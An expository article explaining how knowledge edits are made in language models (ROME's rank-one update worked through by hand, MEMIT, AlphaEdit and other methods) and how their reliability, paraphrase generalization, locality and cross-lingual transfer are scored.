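# Cross-lingual and paraphrase generalization of knowledge edits in language models

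## What a knowledge edit is and how it is made

A knowledge edit changes one fact in a trained language model's output without retraining the whole model. Language models learn facts from their training data, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a single fact is very expensive, so researchers look for cheaper methods. The input to an edit is usually one sentence in one language, and researchers usually hope the correction will hold wherever the fact comes up.

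*BABELEDITS* (Green, Gaschi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test edits in 60 languages, illustrates the task with the physicist Richard Feynman. If a model outputs Mary Louise Bell as the name of his wife, the edit should change the output to Gweneth Howarth. Researchers in the field write this as a subject, a relation and an object, with an arrow from the old object to the new one: (Richard Feynman, wife, Mary Louise Bell → Gweneth Howarth). To make the edit, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, here "Who is Richard Feynman's wife?", and pair it with the new answer.

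An edited model passes only a weak test when it answers "Gweneth Howarth" to that exact prompt. Someone else may ask "Who is Dick Feynman's wife?" or reword the question entirely. An Italian speaker may ask "Chi è la moglie di Richard Feynman?" Here English is the edit language, in which the model received the new fact, and Italian is the test language. Another person may ask what Feynman's wife did for a living. To answer "designer", as expected, the model has to combine the edited fact with Howarth's occupation. An edit can succeed on the original prompt and fail on any of these questions, so papers score them separately.

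### The parts of the model that matter

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Many editing experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta with 32 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

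Each layer adds the outputs of two sub-layers to the hidden state. The attention sub-layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sub-layer then transforms each token's vector separately. In these models, attention only draws on the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at a token can't depend on later ones. In "Who is Richard Feynman's wife?", the hidden state at "Feynman" therefore contains nothing about the word "wife". In the Italian question, the name comes at the end, after "la moglie di", so the hidden state at the name already contains information about the relation.

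The MLP, in its simplest form, consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the nonlinearity turn the hidden state into a longer vector, and the second matrix, W, brings it back to the original size. Editing methods treat W as a lookup table in which the longer vector is the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) Any matrix can serve as this kind of memory, so this is not specific to transformers, the architecture described here. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same editing method to a model with a different architecture.

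The main early evidence that facts can be found in the MLP comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran factual prompts through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and added noise to the subject tokens, so that the model tended to lose the right answer. Then they put back hidden states from the noise-free run, one at a time, to see which restored the answer. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs across consecutive layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

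Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. This holds on average, but there are exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi". Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that the layer where a method writes an edit need not be the layer where the model stores the fact.

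### A ROME edit, step by step

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this result. It is one of the locate-then-edit methods, which pick a place in the network and compute a small change to the weights there. ROME changes one matrix, the W of one chosen layer, in three steps.

The first step is to compute the key, k. ROME runs short texts that end in "Richard Feynman" through the model and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. The preceding words affect this vector, so ROME averages it over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, which the model generates. The average, k, represents Feynman but not the relation "wife", because the texts contain only his name and the arbitrary words before it.

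The relation comes in at the second step, which finds the value. Here ROME leaves all the weights as they are. It replaces the output of the MLP at the last subject token with a trial vector z, runs the rest of the network on the prompt, and adjusts z by gradient descent until "Gweneth Howarth" becomes the likely answer. The quantity it minimizes has two parts:

> (a) −log P("Gweneth Howarth" after "Who is Richard Feynman's wife?"), with z in place, averaged over the random openings
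>
> (b) the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions after "Richard Feynman is a" with z in place and without it

Part (b) is included because the key identifies only Feynman, so the model will also retrieve whatever ROME stores under it when he is mentioned in contexts unrelated to his marriage. Without part (b), the search might settle on a vector that produces the right wife but damages the model's other knowledge about him. The final z from the search is the value v that ROME stores.

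The third step writes the pair into the matrix. Before the edit, W returns Wk for this key. The difference between what it should return and what it does return is the edit residual, r = v − Wk. ROME adds to W a matrix ΔW, which Verma and colleagues write in this form:

> ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The symbols are these:

- W is the second MLP matrix of the chosen layer before the edit, and W + ΔW is the same matrix after it.
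- k is the key, as a column of numbers, and kᵀ is the same key as a row.
- r is the edit residual, a column as long as the hidden state.
- C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that ordinary text produces at this layer. It records how heavily existing keys use each direction of the key space. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number, which scales the result.

The formula is the solution to a small optimization problem. Collect the existing keys as the columns of a matrix K. Among all changes that satisfy ΔW k = r, ROME wants the one that alters the outputs for the existing keys least, that is, the one with the smallest ‖ΔW K‖². The standard method of Lagrange multipliers shows that ΔW C must equal some column λ times kᵀ, so ΔW = λkᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by k gives r = λ(kᵀC⁻¹k), and solving for λ gives the formula. (Meng and colleagues define C as a sum and not an average. The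 scale cancels, since C appears above and below the line.)

A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the name. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of r, so the edit can change the layer's output only by a multiple of r. In Llama-3.1-8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096, so W has nearly 59 million entries, and a ROME edit can alter all of them. Verma and colleagues edited layer 20 of this model and estimated C from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia.

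### The same calculation in two dimensions

A small example, worked by hand, shows that the formula works. Let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that it returns every key unchanged. Let C have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), which means that existing keys lie mostly along the first axis. The key for Feynman is k = (2, 1), and the second step produced v = (0, 3), the layer output that makes the model give the new answer.

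| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old output, Wk | W returns the key itself | (2, 1) |
| Edit residual, r | (0, 3) − (2, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| kᵀC⁻¹ | (2 × ¼, 1 × 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| kᵀC⁻¹k | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 | 2 |
| ΔW | r times (0.25, 0.5) | rows (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1) |
| W + ΔW | add the rows | rows (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 2) |
| New output for k | (0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1, 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1) | (0, 3) |

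The changed matrix returns exactly the wanted value for the edited key k, but it can also change the output for other keys. The key (2, 0) used to return (2, 0) and now returns (1, 1), which is the old output plus half of r. The key (2, −1) still returns (2, −1). In general, the edit adds r multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) to the output for any other key k′. When a reworded or translated question leads to the key k′, the layer's output changes by almost all of r if this ratio is close to 1 and barely changes if it is close to 0.

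Dividing by C steers the change away from directions in which the model already stores a lot. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print the ROME update without C, as r kᵀ / (kᵀk). In the example, that version still returns (0, 3) for the Feynman key, but the key (2, 0), which lies along the crowded first axis, would receive 0.8 of the residual instead of 0.5.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

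ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues present it more as an instrument for studying how models store knowledge than as a practical tool. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once. Because thousands of exact constraints could contradict one another, MEMIT uses a least-squares fit that maps new keys to their new values, and a sample of old keys to their old values, as closely as possible. It also spreads the change over several layers. MEMIT calculates the change required at the last of these layers, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes each layer as contributing an equal portion. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the change, the second makes a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last makes the rest.

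*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, which is that edits accumulate and damage what the model had right. It estimates the existing keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds directions that those keys hardly use, and confines the update to these directions with a projection matrix. In the two-dimensional example, if all the existing keys lay along the first axis, AlphaEdit would write only through the second coordinate, and the output for (2, 0) would not change. Real keys leave few directions completely unused, so the method also accepts directions where C is very small but not zero, which makes the protection approximate.

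AlphaEdit makes a large difference when edits accumulate. After 2,000 successive edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Fang and colleagues found that the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the AlphaEdit figure. They also tested more edits than the original experiments had, and found that performance held through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families.

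### Other ways to edit

The oldest approach is fine-tuning, ordinary training on the new fact. Researchers usually restrict it to part of the network to limit unwanted changes. One variant, FT-M, trains only the second MLP matrix of a single layer to produce the tokens of the new answer. Another, FT-L, also caps how much any single weight may change. Fine-tuning is simple and reliably installs the new answer, but it tends to change unrelated outputs too. In one test, Meng and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train GPT-2 XL on a sentence stating that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The model then described the work of Robert Millikan, another physicist, as the study of the physical and biological aspects of the human mind.

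Methods such as KnowledgeEditor and MEND train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes an edit request and outputs a change to the main model's weights. MEND's hypernetwork produces this change by transforming the gradient that fine-tuning would have used. Once trained, such an editor is fast. Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025) note in *Editing Across Languages*, a survey of multilingual knowledge editing, that its quality depends heavily on what its training data cover. In the Curie test, both KnowledgeEditor and MEND also caused the model to describe Millikan as a man of medicine.

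The remaining methods don't change the model's weights. In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt ("Richard Feynman's wife is Gweneth Howarth"), sometimes with a few worked examples of how to apply such a fact, and relies on the model to use it. The edit is easy to undo and doesn't require access to the weights. However, it takes up room in the prompt, and Durrani and colleagues point out that it takes up more in languages whose words break into many tokens.

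Retrieval-based methods keep edits in an external store and fetch one when a question appears relevant to it. SERAC uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if so, a separate model answers it. GRACE is similar, but stores vectors and substitutes one for the activations at a chosen layer when the input resembles a stored key. All of these methods can fail at the retrieval step if the system does not match an Italian question to the edited fact. Several newer editing methods, in every family, are designed for more than one language.

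### One phrasing, in one language

Locate-then-edit methods change the weights, which are used in every computation, so they have no retrieval step that could miss the Italian question. But the key came from texts that end in the words "Richard Feynman", and the value came from a search that raised the probability of one answer to one English question, constrained by a second English phrase. The statistics in C also came from English text, at least in the experiments of Verma and colleagues, who stress that every quantity in the update comes from the edit language. The equation that the final matrix must satisfy, ΔW k = r, concerns a single key.

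Only the random openings vary. They make the edit less sensitive to the text before the prompt, but the question itself stays the same. The calculation never uses the name "Dick Feynman", the words "la moglie di" or the word "designer". It also doesn't check that the answer comes out right in a language that writes Howarth's name in another script, and therefore with different tokens from those whose probability the search raised.

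A ROME edit changes a fact only in the direction from subject to object, and Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits. A model edited to name Gweneth Howarth as Feynman's wife may therefore still fail to answer whom Gweneth Howarth married. If the edit also works for a reworded question or an Italian one, that is because the unedited part of the network already maps the question to a similar key, and the later layers can turn the same residual into a suitable answer.

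## Deciding what an edit should change and how to score it

A test of an edit starts with a list of questions and a decision, for each one, about whether the answer should change. For the Feynman edit, the list could look like this:

| Question | Should the answer change? | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Richard Feynman's wife? | Yes | Gweneth Howarth |
| Who was Richard Feynman married to? | Yes | Gweneth Howarth |
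| Who is Dick Feynman's wife? | Yes | Gweneth Howarth |
| Chi è la moglie di Richard Feynman? | Yes | Gweneth Howarth |
| What did Richard Feynman's wife do for a living? | Yes | Designer |
| Where was Richard Feynman born? | No | Same as before the edit |
| When did construction of the Eiffel Tower end? | No | Same as before the edit |
| In what year did Richard Feynman marry his wife? | Disputable | 1952 or 1960 |
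| Was Feynman ever married to Mary Louise Bell? | Disputable | Yes or no |

Feynman married Mary Louise Bell in 1952 and, after their divorce, Gweneth Howarth in 1960. The edit could be a correction that names his most recent wife, in which case the wedding year becomes 1960 and Bell remains a former wife. But it could also describe an imaginary history in which Howarth took Bell's place. Then the wedding may still have happened in 1952, and nobody can say when the couple's children were born or what a biography of Feynman would contain.

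Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect such cases to the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs after learning something new. A new fact often fits several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. Edits also come without context, so a sentence that puts the Space Needle in London has no source or surrounding conversation to help interpret it.

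In their own experiments, Hase and colleagues trained models from scratch on a partly artificial world with known dependencies between facts, such as where a person studied affecting their likely occupation. They used a Bayesian model of the same world to calculate the probability that each answer should have after an edit. Real facts don't come with such a model, but a workable rule is to require a change only if the new answer is the same under every reasonable reading of the edit. "Designer" passes this test because it depends only on who the wife is and what Howarth did, but the wedding year fails. Testers can leave disputable questions out of the score, or state in advance which reading they adopt. Such questions are common because Green and colleagues draw the new object of each edit at random from facts about other subjects, which usually makes the edit false.

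Some relations have several right answers even before an edit. In CounterFact, a widely used set of deliberately false edits from Meng and colleagues, the expected answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", although Hase and colleagues found that a Google search lists 13 professions for him. The relation "wife" also has more than one right answer for Feynman, who married three times.

### Five criteria

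Researchers group the questions by what they test, and report a score for each group. These are the definitions, with the other names that papers use:

- Reliability is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, or to its translation. Other names are efficacy, efficacy score and efficacy success.
- Paraphrase generalization is the share of edits that still hold when someone rewords the question in the same language. Other names are generality, generalization, generalizability, paraphrase score and paraphrase success.
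- Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers the edit leaves unchanged. Other names are specificity, neighborhood score and neighborhood success.
- Portability is the share of correct answers to questions that use the edited fact without merely restating it. For multi-step questions, such as the one about the wife's work, papers also report multi-hop accuracy.
- Cross-lingual transfer is the extent to which an edit made in one language changes answers in another language that took no part in the edit. Papers also call this cross-lingual propagation or cross-lingual generalization.

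Papers can use the same metric name for different tests. Green and colleagues count the question about "Dick Feynman" under portability, but another paper might treat it as a paraphrase. Durrani and colleagues use the term broadly, including for transfer to a different variant of the model.

Locality tests vary in how closely their "unrelated" questions resemble the edited fact. For example, one CounterFact edit changes Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris, and its neighborhood question is about Carlo Rovelli, who also worked in Pittsburgh. This question would reveal damage to the model's link between people and Pittsburgh, but a question about a London clock tower probably wouldn't.

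Papers also differ on what they compare the answer with. If locality means agreement with the model's own earlier answers, an unedited model scores 100% by definition, but it can score lower on other measures. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 35.7% for the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about half of one test set, and zero on the other half. A low score on such a measure after an edit is therefore not necessarily caused by the edit.

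For cross-lingual editing, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let p be the model before the edit, p′ the model after it, y the new answer in the edit language, and x a question in the test language. The edited model should satisfy:

> p′(x) = the translation of y, if x translates a question that the edit should affect
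>
> p′(x) = p(x), for every other x

The second line is a locality requirement in the test language. An English edit doesn't meet the definition if it leads the model to answer the Italian question correctly but disrupts other Italian answers. Testers can therefore measure the other criteria again for each pair of edit language and test language. The 60 languages of *BABELEDITS* form 3,540 such pairs, counting each direction separately.

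### One answer under five scoring rules

Every criterion also needs a rule for deciding when an answer counts as correct. Suppose, as an invented case, that a model splits "Gweneth Howarth" into the tokens Gwen, eth, How and arth. After the edit, someone asks who Feynman's wife is, and the model generates "Gweneth Bell", a mixture of the new name and the old one. Its predictions along the correct answer are as follows:

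| Text after the question | Correct next token | Model's top-ranked token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | Gwen, probability 0.6 | Gwen |
| Gwen | eth, 0.9 | eth |
| Gweneth | How, 0.3 | Bell, 0.5 |
| Gweneth How | arth, 0.95 | arth |

The probability of the whole new answer is the product 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.154. Let the old answer start with "Mary" at 0.1, followed by "Louise" and "Bell" at 0.9 each, which gives 0.081. The common scoring rules then produce these results:

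| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the old one | 0.154 against 0.081 | Pass |
| Top-ranked first token correct | Gwen | Pass |
| Share of tokens correct under teacher forcing | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Token F1 | One of two words shared | 0.5 |
| Exact match in free generation | "Gweneth Bell" is not "Gweneth Howarth" | Fail |

The probability comparison covers only two candidates and leaves out "Gweneth Bell", which at 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27 is more probable than either. The first-token rule is even looser, since any name beginning with "Gwen" would pass.

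In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever the model would have produced. In the last row of the predictions table, the model receives "How", which it would not have chosen, and easily adds "arth", so its mistake counts as one wrong token out of four. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with free generation (autoregressive decoding), where the model continues from its own output and one wrong token can change everything after it.

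Token F1 measures overlap and ignores word order. It is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. Both are ½ here, so F1 is also ½. Counting tokens from the model's tokenizer instead of words would raise it to 0.57. Because F1 gives partial credit, it can hide complete failure. When Wang and colleagues edited Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B in English with MEND, the answers to the edit prompts had an average F1 of 56.57 out of 100, but none matched the correct answer exactly.

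The scoring rule can also change which editing method appears best. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) edited the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J in batches of 16 facts and compared four methods on CounterFact. MEMIT came first, with 86.6%, when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one; putting the new facts in the prompt scored 79.4%. MEMIT came last when the score was the share of answer tokens ranked first, with 31.2% against 39.1% for the prompt method. When the correct answer had to appear in freely generated text, MEMIT scored 46.2% and the prompt method 51.1%.

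Scoring rules may also affect conclusions about whether edits survive further training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, made 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J and then fine-tuned the model on other tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Edit success fell by 30.11 percentage points on zsRE, a question-answering set, but by only 4.76 points on CounterFact. Cheng and colleagues think the scoring rules probably explain the difference, since a CounterFact edit counts as successful as long as the new object is more probable than the old one. But the two sets also contain different facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rules.

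Exact match can reject correct answers that contain extra words, such as "Her name was Gweneth Howarth." Several test sets therefore accept any generated text that contains the expected answer or an alias of it. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 cases by hand and found that this method missed few correct answers but accepted some wrong ones. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with "Rome" as the expected answer, the model wrote about the Italian Parliament, and the text passed only because it later claimed that he was born in Rome. False matches became more frequent once the output exceeded about 30 tokens.

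A second language model can act as judge instead. In the hand-checked CounterFact cases, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the human raters 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for string matching. The smaller Mistral-7B agreed only 64.7% of the time, so a judge needs checking against human ratings before anyone relies on it.

### How much free generation lowers the scores

Much of the editing literature relies on teacher forcing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how far this inflates results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections, and for each model kept only the questions it got wrong before editing. They also used 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact. They tested six editing methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, except that one method did not run on one model.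 They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

Yang and colleagues scored each edit in two ways. The conventional test gave the model the bare question and the correct earlier tokens of the answer, then measured the share of tokens it got right. The realistic test added task instructions, let the model generate freely until it produced a stop marker, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer was correct. Average reliability fell from 95.6% in the conventional test to 43.8% in the realistic one on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. Because it fell sharply on the two older datasets as well as on the new one, QAEdit, harder questions can't be the main explanation.

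Paraphrase generalization fell less on CounterFact, from 40.5% to 28.3%, partly because it started low. A few methods improved, including MEMIT on Mistral-7b, which rose from 53.9% to 58.3%.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row of results keeps the changes from the rows above it. The numbers are reliability in percent. WISE is a method that stores edits in a separate memory module.

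| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation, cut at the length of the correct answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

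For every method except GRACE, scores fell more when answers were no longer cut to the right length than when teacher forcing was removed, though the study is best known for its finding on teacher forcing. ROME lost 7.9 points when the model had to continue from its own tokens, and another 22.7 when its answers were no longer cut. When the prompt contained only the question, removing teacher forcing alone made little difference for most methods. FT-M stayed at 100% and ROME slipped from 98.5% to 96.7%, but WISE fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. GRACE lost most of its score when instructions preceded the question, which fits a method that identifies an edited question by its similarity to a stored vector.

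Some edited models gave the right answer but then continued badly. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then repeated his name over and over. Another correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, but falsely added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. The low score of 38.9% combines these outputs with those where the edit failed, so it is not the share of edits for which the model produced the new fact. Scoring each answer twice, once cut short and once in full, would separate failed edits from problems that follow a correct answer.

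Edits also had to remain effective as more were made. After 1,000 successive QAEdit edits, average reliability in the realistic test was between 6.5% and 12.4%, depending on the model.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* follows Yang and colleagues and makes free generation a core measure. *KLOD* (2026) instead keeps teacher forcing for its main reliability and paraphrase scores, but also tests free generation on 500 CounterFact cases after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. Its main conclusions held in that test, which suggests that comparisons between methods can remain valid under teacher forcing even when it inflates their scores.

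*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) accepts that teacher forcing inflates results but criticizes using a judge. Most expected answers have fewer than five tokens, while the test templates often let the model write up to 512. A judge also evaluates only the text, so it can't establish whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

### The unedited baseline and the native edit

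A score after editing means little without the unedited model's score on the same test. The unedited model may already give the new answer. In a comparison between two answers, a model with no information about either will rank the new one higher about half the time, and scoring by matching tokens gives credit for words that many answers share. Some tests also include questions whose answers should stay the same, which an unedited model gets right automatically.

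Pohl and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. On MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions, GPT-J edited with MEMIT got 21.1% of the answer tokens right, only slightly more than the unedited model's 20.4%. On RippleEdits, which covers several kinds of logical consequence, the unedited model scored 54.3% in free generation and beat all four editing methods. This is partly by design, since RippleEdits includes questions that check for forgetting, which the unedited model always answers correctly.

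In tests across languages, a second comparison is necessary. If an English edit produces the right answer to only 40% of Italian questions, the edit may have failed to cross over, or the method may work poorly in Italian in any case. A native edit, made directly in Italian with the same method and scored on the same questions, helps to tell these apart. Invented percentages for three test languages show what the two controls add:

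| Test language | Unedited | English edit | Native edit | Gain from English edit | Share of native gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 60 | 95 | 5 | 5/40 = 0.13 |
| German | 10 | 55 | 95 | 45 | 45/85 = 0.53 |
| Swahili | 5 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 35/40 = 0.88 |

The English edit gets its highest raw score in Italian and its lowest in Swahili. Subtracting the baseline puts Italian last, because the model already gave most of the target answers in Italian before the edit. The last column divides the gain from the English edit by the gain from the native edit, and Swahili ranks highest on this ratio. Even the native edit works badly in Swahili, but the English edit achieves most of the same gain.

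Published results include cases of this kind. Wang and colleagues made ROME edits to Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B in English and scored reworded questions by exact match. The model got 55.1% right in English and 3.3% in Chinese, but edits made in Chinese reached only 12.8% on the Chinese questions. Failed transfer therefore explains only part of the gap between 55.1% and 3.3%, since much of it remains when the edit doesn't have to cross languages. Their main results table has no row for the unedited model, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of the native gain transferred.

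Averages can hide changes in both directions. If the number of correct answers rises from 55 to 60, five answers could have improved, or fifteen could have improved while ten got worse. Cheng and colleagues address a similar problem by tracking each edit separately and counting those that succeed at first but fail after further training. The same method works for comparing an edited model with the unedited one.

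The share of the native gain is unstable when the native edit achieves little. If a model answers 5% of questions correctly before editing, 7% after an English edit and 8% after a native edit, the share is 0.67, but it is based on gains of only two and three questions per hundred. The three scores should therefore always be reported with the share. The native edit is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because a method that works poorly in the test language could do better with an edit made in English.

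## Testing an edit on reworded questions

People who ask about Feynman's marriage don't know which sentence someone used to edit the model, so a useful edit has to hold for other wordings. Paraphrase tests check whether it does within one language. They also help to interpret cross-lingual tests, because if an English edit fails on a reworded English question, its failure on an Italian one may have little to do with Italian.

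### The paraphrases in zsRE and CounterFact

Many editing papers take their paraphrases from zsRE or CounterFact. The facts in zsRE are written as questions. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 zsRE records, each with one fact to edit, one paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. In this format, the edit prompt for the Feynman record would be "Who is Richard Feynman's wife?" and the test paraphrase could be "Who was Richard Feynman married to?" Before any edit, GPT-2 XL scored 21.3% on the paraphrases and 22.2% on the edit prompts, so a method that changed nothing would still score above 20% on both.

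In CounterFact, the model completes an unfinished statement. The edit prompt could be "Richard Feynman's wife is", and the paraphrase "Richard Feynman was married to". The edited statements are false, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Meng and colleagues reported that ROME combined good paraphrase generalization with good locality, whereas competing methods did worse on one or the other. But they used the lenient comparison with the old object. Yang and colleagues used stricter rules, and average scores on CounterFact paraphrases stayed below 50%, although the methods and models also differed.

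Both Feynman rewordings change very little. They keep his full name, stand alone, and remain questions asked in the same direction. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the usual paraphrases keep the linguistic form of the edit prompt, so researchers test an edit made with a statement on other statements. A single rewording per fact, as in zsRE, also can't distinguish edits that hold for nearly every wording from those that happened to pass once. Testers can write several rewordings for each edit and report both the average score and the share of edits that pass on every rewording.

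### Harder rewordings

A tougher test changes something that these paraphrases keep fixed. For the Feynman edit, it could include the following, roughly in order of distance from the edit prompt:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Other syntax | Name the woman who was married to Richard Feynman. |
| Another name for the subject | Who is Dick Feynman's wife? |
| Text before the question | Answer in a few words and do not explain. Who is Richard Feynman's wife? |
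| Reversed question | Whose wife is Gweneth Howarth? |
| Challenge from the user | Gweneth Howarth? That can't be right. Who is Richard Feynman's wife? |
| Long free text | A paragraph about the marriage as the edit, and a reworded request for its content |

Syntax matters because it determines which words come before the subject's name, and the hidden state at the name depends only on those words. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edited model that answers correctly about "the president of the U.S." but fails on "the U.S. leader", where the relation comes after the name instead of before it. The paper's own method, CoT2Edit, retrieves the new fact from a store, adds it to the prompt and has the model reason step by step, so it doesn't need keys in the weights. Fu and colleagues report 89% on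 reworded questions with 20,000 to 30,000 edits in the store.

Another name changes the very tokens from which ROME and MEMIT compute the key. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested this on a part of RippleEdits that covers well-known people and things. If an edit changes the sibling of the musician Prince, for instance, the model should also name the new sibling for "Prince Roger Nelson". They tested paraphrases and challenges on CounterFact. On each dataset they made 120 edits, one at a time, and restored the original model after each. The results are accuracies in percent, apparently with partial credit for answers of several tokens:

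| Model and method | CounterFact, edit prompt | Paraphrase | First challenge | Second challenge | RippleEdits, edit prompt | Another name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 100 | 80 | 36 | 7 | 96 | 53 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 81 | 45 | 25 | 3 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT2-XL, in-context editing | 99 | 70 | 6 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME | 100 | 81 | 3 | 41 | 99 | 73 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 12 | 54 | 98 | 79 |
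| LLaMA2-7B, in-context editing | 100 | 89 | 0 | 5 | 93 | 5 |

ROME lost about 20 points on paraphrases in both models, and 26 to 43 points when the question used another name for the subject. Fine-tuning on GPT2-XL, which is not in the table, fell from 97% on the edit prompts to 9% on the paraphrases. In-context editing almost always failed with another name, even though the new fact was in the prompt. This method doesn't change the weights, so a mismatched key can't explain the failure. LLaMA2-7B evidently connects many of these names with the original ones, because ROME reached 73% on the same questions, so the format of the prompt may be part of the problem.

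An edit probably carries over to some aliases more easily than others. "Dick Feynman" ends in the same word as "Richard Feynman", and ROME takes its key from the last token of the name, so the two keys should be similar. A good test therefore includes aliases with a different last word, such as "Prince" for "Prince Roger Nelson". It should also include other people who share the last word, such as Feynman's sister Joan, because an edit that makes the model give Gweneth Howarth as Joan's spouse has also changed facts about the wrong person. Liu and colleagues found this kind of error when an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 led the model to also credit Musk or his company Tesla with the iPhone 11. The keys for the two phones had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

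ROME puts random text before the prompts it uses to compute an edit, which seems to help the edit still work when other text comes before the question. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding task instructions lowered ROME's score by only a few points.

A reversed question makes Gweneth Howarth the subject, and ROME needs a second edit to answer it, probably because different subjects have dissimilar keys. Liu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A change stored under Feynman's key therefore barely affects the layer's output at "Howarth". Reversed questions only suit relations that pair each subject with one object. If an edit changes someone's workplace to Paris, "Who works in Paris?" still has many correct answers.

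The two challenges in the table come from earlier work on how edited models respond to doubt. In the first, the user repeats the prompt with the new answer, says it contradicts their understanding, and asks the model to rethink. The second states the old fact, inserts a reply that agrees and apologizes, and then asks again. Cao and colleagues describe the second as stronger. It lowered scores more than the first on GPT2-XL, but on LLaMA2-7B every method in the table scored higher on the second.

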